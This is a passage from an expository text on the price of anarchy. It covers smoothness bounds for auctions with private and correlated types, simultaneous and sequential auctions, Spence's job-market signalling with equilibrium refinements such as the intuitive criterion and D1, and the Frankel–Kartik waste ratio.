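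To prove this for any smooth auction, let $s$ be a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. A player with type $v_i$ draws imaginary types for everyone else from the prior. Let $w$ be the list made up of her real type and these imaginary types. She then plays $a_i^*(w)$, which she can do because it depends only on her own type and her random draws. In equilibrium this cannot raise her expected payoff, so averaging over her own type gives

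$$E\big[u_i(s(v); v_i)\big] \ge E\big[u_i(a_i^*(w), s_{-i}(v_{-i}); w_i)\big].$$

Independence enters at this point. The others' real types do not depend on hers, so their real actions are independent of the entire list $w$, including her own type $w_i$. Her expected payoff from deviating is therefore the same as if somebody had drawn two unrelated lists from the prior, $w$ to determine the values and $t$ to determine the actions. This is true for every player, so the payoffs can be added up inside a single expectation. Applying smoothness to each pair of lists gives

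$$\sum_i E\big[u_i(s(v); v_i)\big] \ge E_{w,t}\big[\lambda\,\text{Opt}(w) - \mu\,R(s(t))\big] = \lambda\,E[\text{Opt}(v)] - \mu\,E[R(s(v))].$$

The last equality holds because $w$, $t$ and $v$ all have the same distribution. Adding expected revenue to both sides, as before, gives

$$E[W] \ge \frac{\lambda}{\mu}\,E[\text{Opt}].$$

The proof of the extension theorem for private types compares one list of values with actions that players chose under a different list, so it needs the smoothness inequality to hold at every action profile, not just in equilibrium. The proof also uses the fact that revenue depends only on the actions. Roughgarden and colleagues report that the bound also holds for players with vanishing regret, even if each player draws a new type in every round.

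### Earlier definitions for private types

In 2012, before the revenue-based definition appeared, Roughgarden and Syrgkanis independently extended smoothness to private types. Both subtracted a multiple of welfare instead of revenue. This causes a difficulty because welfare depends on values as well as actions. After sampling, the subtracted term would be the welfare of actions chosen for types $t$ but evaluated at the values $w$, which is not the equilibrium welfare.

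Roughgarden deals with this in the definition itself. Let $c^*(w)$ be the optimal actions for types $w$. The game is smooth if

$$\sum_i u_i(c_i^*(w), a_{-i}; w_i) \ge \lambda\,W(c^*(w); w) - \mu\,W(a; t)$$

for all lists of types $w$ and $t$ and every action profile $a$ that is feasible for $t$. The guarantee is then $\lambda/(1+\mu)$. Syrgkanis calls the same condition universal smoothness, but shows that many games do not need it. If every type has the same actions available and welfare is the sum of the players' payoffs, ordinary smoothness for each list of known types is enough. The proof uses the equilibrium condition a second time. No type can gain by acting as another type would, so the mismatched welfare is on average no higher than the equilibrium welfare.

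Traffic needs the stronger condition because a driver cannot take a route meant for someone else's journey. The proof of the $5/2$ bound for affine delays already meets this condition, because it compares the numbers of drivers on each road in two outcomes without requiring drivers to make the same journeys in both. Roughgarden concludes that expected total travel time is at most $5/2$ times the expected optimum when journeys are private and independent. If drivers instead have private amounts of traffic to send, the bound is about 2.618, as it is for known amounts.

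The revenue-based definition is better suited to auctions in which bidders pay what they bid. It gives bounds for these auctions without assuming that no bidder bids above her value.

### Correlated types

If types are correlated, a player's own type is evidence about what the others are doing, and the extension theorem can fail badly. In one of Roughgarden's family of traffic examples, 100 drivers choose among 110 parallel roads, each of which takes as many hours to travel as it has drivers. A random draw makes ten roads public and gives each driver one private road. Each driver knows which 11 roads she can use, but not which of them is private.

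If all drivers took their private roads, the total would be 100 hours. But a driver can't tell her 11 roads apart, so there is an equilibrium in which everybody chooses at random. On average, a driver on a public road meets nine others and takes ten hours. The expected total is about 918 hours, or 9.2 times the optimum. With $n$ drivers and about $\sqrt{n}$ public roads, the ratio grows roughly like $\sqrt{n}$.

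Sampling imaginary types does not help these drivers. The others crowd onto ten of a driver's 11 roads, and she cannot learn from an imaginary draw which one is free. The extension proof requires traffic to be independent of her type, and if it were, a road she could use would carry 0.9 other drivers on average.

The same thing can happen in auctions. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* gives an example in which many goods are each sold in a separate first-price auction. There are a million buyers, and each would pay up to 1 for any one of 1,001 goods. In nine cases out of ten, 1,000 of these goods are the same for all buyers, and the last is a reserve good that no other buyer wants. Two outsiders value each reserve good at 0.1 and bid it up to that price. A buyer could guarantee herself her reserve good by bidding just over 0.1 on all 1,001 goods. But in the remaining case, nobody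 else wants any of her goods, so she would win them all and pay about 100. Since this happens one time in ten, the plan would cost her at least 10 on average for something worth 1.

She can therefore afford to bid that much on at most 100 of the goods, and she usually misses her reserve good. Welfare in every equilibrium is at most 28 per cent of the optimum, and this share tends to zero as the number of buyers grows. With independent types, the same auctions would achieve at least 63 per cent of the optimum.

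### Deviations that need only one's own type

Correlation does no harm if each player's deviation depends only on her own type. Roughgarden and colleagues call this smoothness with private deviations. A player can then play $a_i^*(v_i)$ against her real rivals without inventing any types. For each list $v$, the values and the actions both come from $v$, so adding up and averaging gives

$$\sum_i E\big[u_i(s(v); v_i)\big] \ge \lambda\,E[\text{Opt}(v)] - \mu\,E[R(s(v))]$$

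for any joint distribution of types. The guarantee is again $\lambda/\mu$.

Theorem 4.6 in the survey by Roughgarden and colleagues states this result but assumes only that the auction is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth. As worded, the theorem is false, because the auctions with a million buyers are smooth in that sense. The surrounding discussion makes clear that the theorem also requires private deviations.

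The first-price auction for a single object has them, since a bidder can always bid half her own value. The generalized second-price auction, which search engines have used to sell advertising positions, has them too. It assigns the best positions to the highest bidders in order, and each pays the next bid down for every click. If advertisers never bid above their values, bidding half one's value gives a guarantee of $1/4$, and Roughgarden reports that later work raised it to 0.342. Both figures hold for correlated types.

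Roughgarden and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that private deviations are likely to exist if players can express their full valuations in their bids. They add that for auctions with private deviations, the guarantee holds even if bidders receive arbitrary information about one another's values before bidding.

### The all-pay auction

In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins but everybody pays her own bid. Many contests have this form, where the bids are the work that people put in and the losers cannot get it back. The auction has no pure equilibrium when the values are known, but the proof that it is $(1/2, 1)$-smooth uses only fixed bids.

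Suppose the highest value is $v$ and the highest bid among that bidder's rivals is $m$. She deviates to a bid drawn uniformly between 0 and $v$. She wins with probability at least $1 - m/v$ and pays $v/2$ on average, whether she wins or not. Her expected payoff is therefore at least

$$v\left(1 - \frac{m}{v}\right) - \frac{v}{2} = \frac{v}{2} - m.$$

All other bidders deviate to 0 and cannot lose anything. Since $v$ is the optimal welfare and revenue is at least $m$, the deviations satisfy the inequality with $\lambda = 1/2$ and $\mu = 1$. By the extension theorem, every Bayes–Nash equilibrium with independent types achieves at least half the expected optimal welfare, where welfare counts the losers' payments as the seller's gain.

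The random bid is better here than a fixed bid of $v/2$. A bidder who bids $v/2$ can lose to a rival bid only slightly higher, which leaves her with a payoff of $-v/2$. With $\lambda = 1/2$, the inequality then requires $\mu = 2$, which would lower the guarantee to $1/4$.

These deviations are not private, because a bidder must know whether she has the highest value. If all bidders drew random bids, many with lower values would pay without winning. Suppose one bidder has a value of 1 and bids 1, and nine others each have a value of 0.9 and bid 0. If the nine deviated to random bids, each would lose 0.45 on average, for a total of about 4, while the inequality allows a total loss of only 0.5. In 2017 Roughgarden and colleagues listed the price of anarchy of all-pay auctions with correlated values as an open problem.

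### Many auctions at once

Sellers on a site like eBay run separate auctions, but a buyer's value for one good may depend on what else she wins. Syrgkanis and Tardos found a condition on valuations under which smoothness of each auction carries over to all of them together. Roughgarden and colleagues call such valuations complement-free. A valuation is complement-free if there are several price lists for the goods such that the value of any bundle $S$ is its total on whichever list makes it highest:

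$$v_i(S) = \max_{\ell} \sum_{j \in S} w_{ij}^{\ell}.$$

Suppose a buyer values A at 10, B at 8 and both together at 14. The lists $(10, 4)$ and $(6, 8)$ produce these values. More generally, any valuation with diminishing returns is complement-free. (Economists call such valuations submodular.)

The composition theorem states that if every auction is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth and all players have complement-free valuations, then the auctions, held simultaneously, form a single $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth auction. The proof starts with an optimal allocation and, for each player, a list that gives the exact value of her optimal bundle. It then replaces her value for every bundle with the bundle's total on that list. Her value for each good no longer depends on which others she wins, so the smoothness inequalities of the individual auctions can be added together.

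Returning to the true valuations cannot weaken the bound. A player's true value for a bundle is the highest total on any of her lists, so deviating is worth at least as much to her as the proof assumed. The optimum for the pretended values is also at least as high as the true optimum, because the pretended and true values are equal at the true optimal allocation.

It follows that simultaneous first-price auctions achieve at least $1-1/e$ of the expected optimal welfare if players have independent, complement-free valuations. If some of the auctions are all-pay, the guarantee is one half, since a $(1-1/e, 1)$-smooth auction is also $(1/2, 1)$-smooth. But composition does not preserve private deviations, because with several goods a player's deviation depends on which bundle she should get. This is why a collection of auctions can lose its welfare guarantee when valuations are correlated, even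 if each auction would keep its guarantee on its own.

For a single object and independent values, the exact price of anarchy of the first-price auction is $1-1/e^2$. With many goods, the bound of $1-1/e$ is tight, as *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* (2013) proves for submodular valuations, even when bidders know each other's values. Roughgarden and colleagues use a simpler example to explain the loss. Two bidders each want one of two identical goods, worth 1, and may bid on only one of them. In one equilibrium, each picks a good at random and bids at most $x$ with probability $x/(1-x)$, for $x$ up to $1/2$. A bid of $x$ then wins with probability $1/(2(1-x))$ and gains $1-x$ if it wins, so every bid in the range has an expected payoff of $1/2$. Each good goes unsold a quarter of the time, and expected welfare is $3/2$ instead of 2. With $n$ bidders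 and $n$ goods, the share of goods sold falls towards $1-1/e$ as $n$ grows. Pure equilibria need not exist, but Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues show in *Non-Price Equilibria in Markets of Discrete Goods* (2011) that they are always efficient when they do.

The guarantee is weaker if the auctions take place one after another. Syrgkanis and Tardos show that a sequence of $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth auctions is $(\lambda,\mu+1)$-smooth when each player's total value is her value for the best outcome she gets in any one auction. For first-price auctions the guarantee is then $(1-1/e)/2$, or about 32 per cent. A player who deviates early could change how her rivals bid later, so she must play as usual until the auction in which she plans to deviate. With private types, she also draws an imaginary type for herself and plays as that type until she deviates.

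A valuation is subadditive if splitting a bundle never reduces its total value. Some subadditive valuations are not complement-free in this sense. Suppose any one or two of three goods are worth 1 in total to a buyer, and all three are worth 2. This valuation is subadditive, but on any price list each pair can total at most 1, so all three goods can total at most 1.5, which is less than their value of 2. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* proves that simultaneous first-price auctions still achieve at least half of the optimal welfare when buyers have independent subadditive valuations. The proof goes beyond smoothness because each player's deviation depends on how the others bid in the particular equilibrium.

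### Goods that are valuable only together

The guarantees no longer hold for goods that are worth little separately, like a left and a right shoe. Hassidim and colleagues show that simultaneous first-price auctions can then have equilibria that achieve an arbitrarily small share of the optimal welfare, even with two bidders who know each other's valuations.

For example, suppose there are 100 goods. The collector values the complete set at 1 and anything less at 0, while the rival values any single good at 0.1 and has no use for a second. The optimal allocation gives the collector everything. In one equilibrium, she bids the same random amount on every good, which is at most $x$ with probability $0.09/(0.1-x)$, for $x$ between 0 and 0.01. The rival picks one good at random and bids at most $y$ on it with probability $99y/(1-y)$, for $y$ between 0 and 0.01.

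The rival gains $0.1-x$ if he wins with a bid of $x$, so each of his bids earns him 0.09 on average. If the collector bids $y$ on every good, she always pays $99y$ for the 99 goods that he ignores. She wins the last good with probability $99y/(1-y)$ and then gains $1-y$, so her expected payoff is zero whatever she bids. She therefore has no reason to bid higher, and she bids nothing 90 per cent of the time. Welfare is about 15 per cent of the optimum. With $m$ goods and a rival who values one at $1/\sqrt{m}$, welfare is at most about $2/\sqrt{m}$ of the optimum. The collector risks paying for many goods and missing the one that would make them useful, which auction theorists call the exposure problem.

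An auction could avoid the exposure problem by accepting bids on every possible bundle, but 100 goods have $2^{100}$ possible bundles. Roughgarden proved that no simple auction can guarantee any fixed share of the optimal welfare for general valuations. Here, an auction is simple if the number of bids each player submits grows more slowly than exponentially in the number of goods.

The proof uses communication complexity, which measures how much information people must exchange to solve a problem when each knows only part of the data. Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira had shown that players who know only their own valuations must exchange exponentially many bits to find an allocation with a guaranteed share of the optimal welfare. But players can find an approximate equilibrium of a simple auction with much less communication. If these equilibria always achieved that share, players could find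 such an allocation with much less communication too, which would contradict the earlier result.

Strictly, the theorem covers approximate equilibria, in which players may still gain a tiny amount by deviating. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) notes that this is weaker than a result for exact equilibria, since allowing more equilibria can only make the worst one worse. The limit on the number of bids is also necessary, because an auction in which bidders report their complete valuations can have optimal equilibria.

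The same technique shows that no simple auction can guarantee more than half of the optimal welfare for subadditive valuations. Simultaneous first-price auctions achieve this bound. For submodular valuations, a gap remained at the time of the survey by Roughgarden and colleagues between the 63 per cent that these auctions guarantee and an upper limit of $1 - 1/(2e)$, or about 82 per cent, for all simple auctions.

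Milder complementarity causes a smaller loss of welfare. Dütting, Kesselheim and Tardos (2015), in *Algorithms as Mechanisms*, use a scale on which $k = 1$ means complement-free and $k = m$ allows any valuation of $m$ goods in which extra goods never reduce value. They study an auction in which bidders bid on bundles and winners pay their bids. The auction solves an easier problem in which goods can be split, then rounds the solution to whole goods. The optimal welfare is at most a constant times $k^2$ times the equilibrium welfare, however many goods are on sale.

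## Costly signalling and its many equilibria

An able job applicant wants employers to know how able she is, whereas a bidder in an auction usually has no reason to tell her rivals what an object is worth to her. Employers cannot take the applicant's word, since a less able applicant would make the same claim. She can instead signal her ability, which means taking a costly action that a less able applicant would not find worth copying. Signalling games usually have infinitely many equilibria, and people waste much more on signals in some than in others, so the price of anarchy depends heavily on which equilibria we consider.

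### Spence's two types of worker

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) illustrates the idea with two types of worker, where $p$ is the share of able workers and $y$ is the amount of education a worker acquires.

| Type | Share of workers | Output | Cost of education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less able | $1-p$ | 1 | $y$ |
| Able | $p$ | 2 | $y/2$ |

The cost of education includes time and effort as well as money. Education adds nothing to output in this example. Employers cannot observe a worker's productivity before hiring her, but they can observe her education. They pay her a wage equal to the productivity they expect from someone with that education. Each worker chooses her education to maximise her wage minus the cost of her education.

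Suppose employers believe that workers with at least $y^*$ units of education are able and that all others are not. They then pay 2 to the first group and 1 to the second. Any education short of $y^*$ is a waste, and so is any beyond it, so each worker chooses either 0 or $y^*$. A less able worker chooses 0 if $1 \ge 2 - y^*$, and an able worker chooses $y^*$ if $2 - y^*/2 \ge 1$. Together, these conditions require

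$$1 \le y^* \le 2.$$

Every $y^*$ in this range gives a separating equilibrium, in which employers judge every worker correctly. Raising $y^*$ from 1 to 2 gives employers no more information, but doubles an able worker's cost from $1/2$ to 1.

Two groups with the same mix of abilities can end up in different equilibria. In one of Spence's examples, employers require 1.1 units of education from men and 1.9 from women. An able man is left with 1.45 after paying for his education, and an able woman with 1.05. Employers need not be prejudiced for this to happen, because their beliefs about each group are correct.

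There are also pooling equilibria, in which all workers acquire the same amount of education. If nobody acquires any, employers pay everyone the average productivity, $1+p$. If employers expect everybody to have $y^*$ units, they may pay $1+p to workers who do and 1 to those who do not. A less able worker then acquires the education as long as $1 + p - y^* \ge 1$, or $y^* \le p$, and so does an able worker, whose cost is lower. An educational requirement can therefore persist even though employers learn nothing about workers' ability from it.

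### Beliefs that nobody tests

In the separating equilibrium with $y^* = 1.5$, an able worker would lose by stopping at 1.2 units. Employers believe that anyone with less than 1.5 units is less able, so they would pay her 1, leaving her with 0.4. They would believe this even though a less able worker would never acquire 1.2 units, since even a wage of 2 would leave her with only 0.8, less than the 1 she gets by acquiring none.

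Spence explains why this belief can last. Employers learn how productive their workers are after hiring them, and revise their beliefs about education. In equilibrium, what they learn does not contradict their beliefs. If nobody applies with 1.2 units of education, employers never learn how productive such workers are, so they have no reason to change their minds.

Small changes to the model can give employers the missing experience. In the textbook chapter *Signalling*, Rasmusen (2005) supposes that one worker in a thousand, regardless of ability, cannot acquire any education. If everyone else pools at a positive level of education, employers conclude that an uneducated worker is of average ability. Any worker can then skip education and earn the same wage, so the pooling breaks down. If one worker in a thousand instead receives free education, again regardless of ability, employers have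 good reason to ignore education, which supports pooling at zero education.

### The price of anarchy in Spence's example

Spence's example is simple enough to illustrate the ratio that Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed a quarter of a century later. A wage is a transfer from employer to worker, while the cost of education is lost. Welfare per worker is therefore the average output, $1+p$, minus the average cost of education. The optimum is $1+p$, with no education. A planner could reach it without knowing which workers are able, because all workers do the same job and telling them apart would not raise output.

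Pooling at zero attains this optimum, so the price of stability is 1. In the least-cost separating equilibrium, with $y^* = 1$, signalling costs each able worker $1/2$, which leaves welfare of $1 + p/2$. In the costliest separating equilibrium, with $y^* = 2$, it costs each able worker 1, and welfare is $1 + p - p = 1$. If all workers pool at $y^* = p$, the highest level possible, the average cost is $(1-p)p + p \cdot p/2$, which leaves welfare of $1 + p^2/2$. With equal numbers of each type, the figures are as follows.

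| Equilibrium ($p = 1/2$) | Less able worker's payoff | Able worker's payoff | Welfare | Share of optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling at 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 100% |
| Least-cost separating | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 83% |
| Pooling at 1/2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 75% |
| Costliest separating | 1 | 1 | 1 | 67% |

No equilibrium is worse than the last one. Any worker can refuse education and still be paid at least 1, because employers expect her to produce at least that much whatever they believe about her type. Each type's equilibrium payoff is therefore at least 1, and so is average welfare. The same argument holds when workers randomise. For a given share $p$ of able workers, the price of anarchy is thus $1/(1+p)$, which approaches $1/2$ as $p$ approaches 1.

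The proof assumes that employers would pay even an unexpected applicant what they believe she is worth. In the survey *Signaling Games*, Sobel (2007) points out that Nash equilibrium alone does not ensure this. For example, employers could threaten to pay nothing to anyone without exactly 1.5 units of education. With $p = 1/2$, all workers would acquire it. The less able would be left with nothing and the able with 0.75, so welfare would be 0.375, or 25 per cent of the optimum. Employers never have to carry out the threat, so they lose nothing by making it. But it is not credible, because an employer who met an uneducated worker would gain by hiring her for any wage below 1. Economists exclude such threats by using perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which every response must be optimal given some belief, even after a signal that nobody was expected to send.

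The lower bound extends to any number of types. If $\theta$ is a worker's productivity and $\theta_L$ is the lowest possible productivity, every worker can secure $\theta_L$ by refusing education, while the optimum is the average, $E[\theta]$. The optimum is therefore at most

$$\frac{E[\theta]}{\theta_L}$$

times the welfare of any equilibrium. With two types, the costliest separating equilibrium attains this ratio. With more types, the worst equilibrium is usually somewhat better. Suppose productivities are 1, 2 and 3, and education costs $y/\theta$. If a worker of productivity 2 burns so much on education that she is left with only 1, a worker of productivity 3 can copy her at two thirds of the cost and keep more.

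This ratio has no universal bound. If half of the workers produce 1 and the other half 99, average output is 50, but the able workers may have to spend 98 each on signalling to prove their ability. Welfare is then 1, or 2 per cent of the optimum. As in the stag hunt, adding the same amount to every payoff also changes the ratio. If every worker in Spence's original example produced 10 units more, the worst equilibrium with $p = 1/2$ would achieve $11/11.5$, or 96 per cent, of the optimum.

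### Reading an unexpected signal

Many of these equilibria depend on strange beliefs. For example, employers may believe that a worker with 1.2 units of education is less able, even though only an able worker could gain by acquiring that much. Game theorists have proposed refinements that exclude such beliefs. The best known is the intuitive criterion, which Cho and Kreps introduced in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). Under this criterion, employers who see an unexpected signal should put no probability on a type that could not improve on its equilibrium payoff by sending it, even if they drew the most favourable conclusion from it, provided that some other type could. The equilibrium fails the test if some type would then be sure to gain by sending the signal.

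In the pooling equilibrium at zero education with $p = 1/2$, everybody earns 1.5. A less able worker who acquired 0.75 units of education would be left with at most 1.25, while an able worker could be left with $2 - 0.375 = 1.625$. Employers should therefore infer that anyone with 0.75 units is able and pay her 2. Able workers would then acquire this education, so the pooling equilibrium fails. The same reasoning rules out pooling at positive levels of education and every separating equilibrium with $y^*$ above 1, leaving only the least-cost separating outcome in this example.

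With three or more types, the intuitive criterion can leave many equilibria. Cho and Sobel (1990), in *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games*, use a stricter test called D1. Under D1, when a worker acquires an unexpected level of education, employers should put no probability on one type if every wage that would at least compensate that type for acquiring it would make a second type strictly better off.

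Under D1, pooling breaks down because the ablest workers in a pool can get slightly more education, and employers will believe they are at least as able as they are. A separating equilibrium with needlessly high education breaks down because a worker can get slightly less without lowering employers' opinion of her. Cho and Sobel prove that only the least-cost separating outcome survives in a broad class of games, if signals vary continuously and sufficiently costly ones exist. They also show that in almost all finite games where every type prefers the same responses, D1 is equivalent to strategic stability, Kohlberg and Mertens's requirement that an outcome survive all small mistakes in the players' strategies.

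Both provisos matter. If education in Spence's example is capped at 0.4 units and $p = 1/2$, the only outcome that survives D1 is that everybody acquires the maximum, because able workers cannot acquire more. Welfare is then 1.2, or 80 per cent of the optimum, which is less than in the least-cost separating equilibrium without a cap.

Cho and Sobel illustrate the need for continuous signals with a game in which two equally common types produce $2/3$ and 1. Each type can choose either no education or one unit, which costs the less productive type $1/2$ and the more productive type $1/4$. The game has three equilibria, which achieve 85, 90 and 100 per cent of the optimal welfare, and all three survive D1.

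*Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria* (Eső and Schummer, 2008) also selects the least-cost separating outcome, but with a different test. A deviation is credible if employers can attribute the signal to exactly one set of types, namely those who would gain by sending it whatever employers believed about which member of the set had sent it. When all types prefer the same responses and higher types can signal at lower cost, only the least-cost separating outcome is immune to credible deviations.

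### When less able workers are rare

Suppose only one worker in a hundred is less able. If nobody acquires education, everyone earns 1.99. In the least-cost separating equilibrium, able workers acquire one unit and are left with 1.5, while less able workers earn 1. Both types are much worse off, yet the intuitive criterion selects this outcome. The selected education level depends only on which types exist, not on how common each type is. If there were no less able workers, nobody would need education, but a single one among a million is enough to make all the others acquire it. Cho and Sobel warn that adding a small probability of a new type can change the selected equilibrium dramatically.

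*Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) uses Spence's two types to explain Joseph Stiglitz's objection to the reasoning behind this selection. If one worker in a hundred is less able, the intuitive criterion rules out pooling at zero education because of signals such as 0.015 units. An able worker who earned 2 with this education would keep 1.9925 after its cost, slightly more than the pooling wage of 1.99, while a less able worker would keep 1.985, slightly less.

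But if employers reason this way, all able workers will acquire 0.015 units of education, and employers will conclude that anyone without education is less able and pay them 1. Less able workers will then prefer to acquire 0.015 units too. Employers who foresee this will pay workers with that education only the average, 1.99, which would leave an able worker with 1.9825 and no reason to acquire it. The criterion changes employers' beliefs about educated workers but not about uneducated ones.

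Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite base a different refinement on this inconsistency in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games* (1993). They interpret an unexpected signal by looking for another equilibrium in which some types send it. If all of these types do at least as well there as in the original equilibrium, and at least one does better, employers should believe that these types sent the signal. The original equilibrium is defeated if it depends on a different belief.

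Suppose, for example, that one worker in a hundred is less able. There is then an equilibrium in which everybody acquires 0.01 units of education, and both types are better off than in the least-cost separating equilibrium. Employers who meet someone with 0.01 units should therefore take her to be of average ability and pay her 1.99. Both types would then choose this education, so the separating equilibrium is defeated. Pooling at zero defeats pooling at 0.01, since it saves everyone the cost of education. In Spence's example, the only undefeated outcome is pooling at zero if most workers are able, and the least-cost separating outcome if most are less able.

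This approach has some experimental support. *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry* (Schmidt and Buell, 2014) studied choices made when a firm knows more than an outside investor. The intuitive criterion predicted these choices poorly, and undefeated equilibrium did better.

With more than two types, several equilibria can remain undefeated. Zeng proposes a further refinement, which in standard signalling games selects the equilibrium that is best for the highest type. In one example, workers have productivities of 1, 2 and 3, with shares of 35, 20 and 45 per cent. If all workers pool at zero education, each earns 2.1. In the selected equilibrium, the two higher types pool at a level of education just high enough to deter the lowest. The highest type is left with 2.13, the middle type with 1.85 and the lowest with 1.

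The middle type would rather stay in the general pool, but once the highest type leaves, the wage for uneducated workers falls to 1.36 and the middle type does better by leaving too. The highest type gains 0.03 from the change, while total welfare falls to about 80 per cent of the optimum.

Other researchers avoid having to interpret unexpected signals. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) list three ways to do so: adding noise so that employers may observe any signal, making signals costly to observe, and modelling how players learn what signals mean.

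### What selection does to the worst case

A refinement shrinks the set of equilibria over which the price of anarchy takes the worst case. In Spence's example, the worst remaining equilibrium achieves these shares of the optimum:

| Share of able workers | All equilibria | Intuitive criterion | Undefeated equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 75% | 57% | 79% | 100% |
| 99% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
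| Worst case over all shares | 50% | 75% | 83% |

The intuitive criterion improves the worst case but also removes the best equilibrium, pooling at zero. Only one outcome remains, so the price of anarchy equals the price of stability, and both are below 1. With $p = 1/2$, the worst equilibrium rises from 67 to 83 per cent of the optimum, and the best falls from 100 to 83 per cent. The choice of refinement matters most when less able workers are rare, because the loss is then almost a quarter under the intuitive criterion and zero under undefeated equilibrium.

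Selection also limits the loss when productivities are far apart. With equal numbers of workers who produce 1 and 99, the least-cost separating equilibrium achieves 51 per cent of the optimum, compared with 2 per cent in the costliest. An able worker spends 49 on education to raise her wage by 98. She spends half the rise because education costs her half as much as it costs a less able worker. If it cost her 90 per cent as much, she would spend 90 per cent of the rise, and welfare would be only 12 per cent of the optimum. So even after selection, the loss has no universal bound unless able workers have a large enough cost advantage. Frankel and Kartik study how the loss in the separating equilibrium depends on this advantage. That equilibrium is essentially unique in their model, which has a continuum of types.

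## The waste ratio: exact loss, type by type

With a continuum of types, almost every worker has rivals only slightly less able than she is, and only one separating equilibrium remains. Frankel and Kartik calculate the share of the reward each type spends on signalling in that equilibrium.

### The only separating equilibrium

An agent's type $\theta$ can be any number from 0 up to some limit, which may be infinite. She knows her type and chooses an action $a \ge 0$, such as an amount of study. An observer sees the action and forms a belief $\hat\theta$ about her type. Her payoff is

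$$V(\hat\theta) - C(a, \theta).$$

The benefit $V$ rises with her perceived type, starting from $V(0) = 0$. The cost $C$ is zero if she does nothing and rises with her action $a$, but each extra unit of action raises $C$ less for a higher type.

Let $A(\theta)$ be the action that type $\theta$ chooses in a separating equilibrium. The lowest type chooses $A(0) = 0$, because the observer would recognise it as the lowest type anyway. The function $A$ also cannot jump. If it did, an agent just above the jump could imitate one just below it, greatly reducing its signalling cost while losing almost no reputation. In Spence's example, employers could demand more education than they needed to tell the two types apart, because no worker had an ability between them.

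The slope of $A$ follows from the temptation to imitate a slightly higher type. For each unit by which an agent raises her perceived type, she gains $V'(\theta)$ and must increase her action by $A'(\theta)$, at a cost of $C_a$ per unit, where $C_a$ is the marginal cost of the action. In equilibrium the gain and the cost balance:

$$C_a(A(\theta), \theta)\,A'(\theta) = V'(\theta).$$

This equation has exactly one solution with $A(0) = 0$. Frankel and Kartik also check that no agent would gain by imitating a much higher or much lower type, which holds because a higher type's marginal cost is always lower.

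### Three payoffs and one ratio

The waste ratio compares three payoffs for the same type. If the agent could prove her type at no cost, she would get the complete-information payoff, $U^{CI}(\theta) = V(\theta)$. In the separating equilibrium she gets $U(\theta) = V(\theta) - C(A(\theta), \theta)$. If she did nothing and the observer took her for the lowest type, she would get the opt-out payoff, $U^O(\theta) = 0$. The waste ratio is the share of the possible gain that she loses:

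$$W = \frac{U^{CI} - U}{U^{CI} - U^O}.$$

The top of this fraction is her signalling cost and the bottom is her reward, so

$$W(\theta) = \frac{C(A(\theta), \theta)}{V(\theta)}.$$

An agent who spends 4 to earn a reputation worth 10 has a waste ratio of 40 per cent. Adding the same amount to all three payoffs would not change the ratio, because it depends only on the differences between them.

Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that nobody could achieve the costless benchmark. The denominator also includes only the agent's private gain, which may be more or less than the information is worth to society.

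### Why the textbook example wastes half

Suppose $V(\theta) = \theta$ and $C(a, \theta) = a/\theta$. The marginal cost is $1/\theta$, so the equilibrium condition becomes $A'(\theta)/\theta = 1$. Then $A'(\theta) = \theta$, so $A(\theta) = \theta^2/2$. The cost is $A(\theta)/\theta = \theta/2$, which is half the reward for every type.

An agent of type 4, for example, chooses an action of 8. This costs her 2 and leaves her with 2. To pass for type 5 she would need an action of 12.5, which would cost her 3.125 and leave her with 1.875. Passing for type 3 would take an action of 4.5 and also leave her with 1.875.

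The half comes from the effort needed to deter each type from imitating the next. The effort needed to move up one step in reputation, from type $t$ to the next type, must exactly offset the step's value to type $t$, or she would take it. An agent of type 4 has to take all the steps below her, but she finds each one easier than the type it was meant to deter. For her, the effort uses up a quarter of the step's value at type 1, half at type 2 and three quarters at type 3, which averages to one half over all the steps.

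In Spence's two-type example, an able worker also spends half of her wage gain, but she has only one type to deter. With a continuum of types, each agent has to deter many, and those just below her have almost the same costs.

### The general formula

The same method works whenever cost is the product of two factors:

$$C(a, \theta) = D(a)\,S(\theta).$$

Frankel and Kartik call $D(a)$ the difficulty of the action and $S(\theta)$ the strain on the type, which falls as $\theta$ rises. They also write the benefit as $V(\theta) = s\,B(\theta)$, where $s$ stands for the stakes. The equilibrium condition is then

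$$D'(A(\theta))\,A'(\theta) = \frac{s\,B'(\theta)}{S(\theta)}.$$

The left side is the derivative of $D(A(\theta))$ with respect to $\theta$. Since $D(A(0)) = D(0) = 0$, integrating from 0 gives

$$D(A(\theta)) = s\int_0^\theta \frac{B'(t)}{S(t)}\,dt.$$

Multiplying by $S(\theta)$ turns this into the cost that type $\theta$ bears, and dividing by $s\,B(\theta)$ gives the waste ratio:

$$W(\theta) = \frac{1}{B(\theta)}\int_0^\theta \frac{S(\theta)}{S(t)}\,B'(t)\,dt.$$

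The stakes cancel, and the difficulty function drops out. The integral adds up the steps of the staircase. Each step has a value proportional to $B'(t)$, and type $\theta$ loses a fraction $S(\theta)/S(t)$ of it.

The simplest result comes from an isoelastic environment, in which $B(\theta) = \theta^\beta$ and $S(\theta) = \theta^{-\sigma}$. The benefit elasticity $\beta$ is the percentage rise in reward for a one per cent rise in perceived type. The strain elasticity $\sigma$ is the percentage fall in the cost of any given action for a one per cent rise in true type. Apart from the factor $S(\theta)$, the integral is now

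$$\int_0^\theta \beta\,t^{\beta-1}\,t^\sigma\,dt = \frac{\beta}{\beta+\sigma}\,\theta^{\beta+\sigma},$$

and multiplying it by $S(\theta)/B(\theta) = \theta^{-(\beta+\sigma)}$ leaves

$$W = \frac{\beta}{\beta+\sigma}.$$

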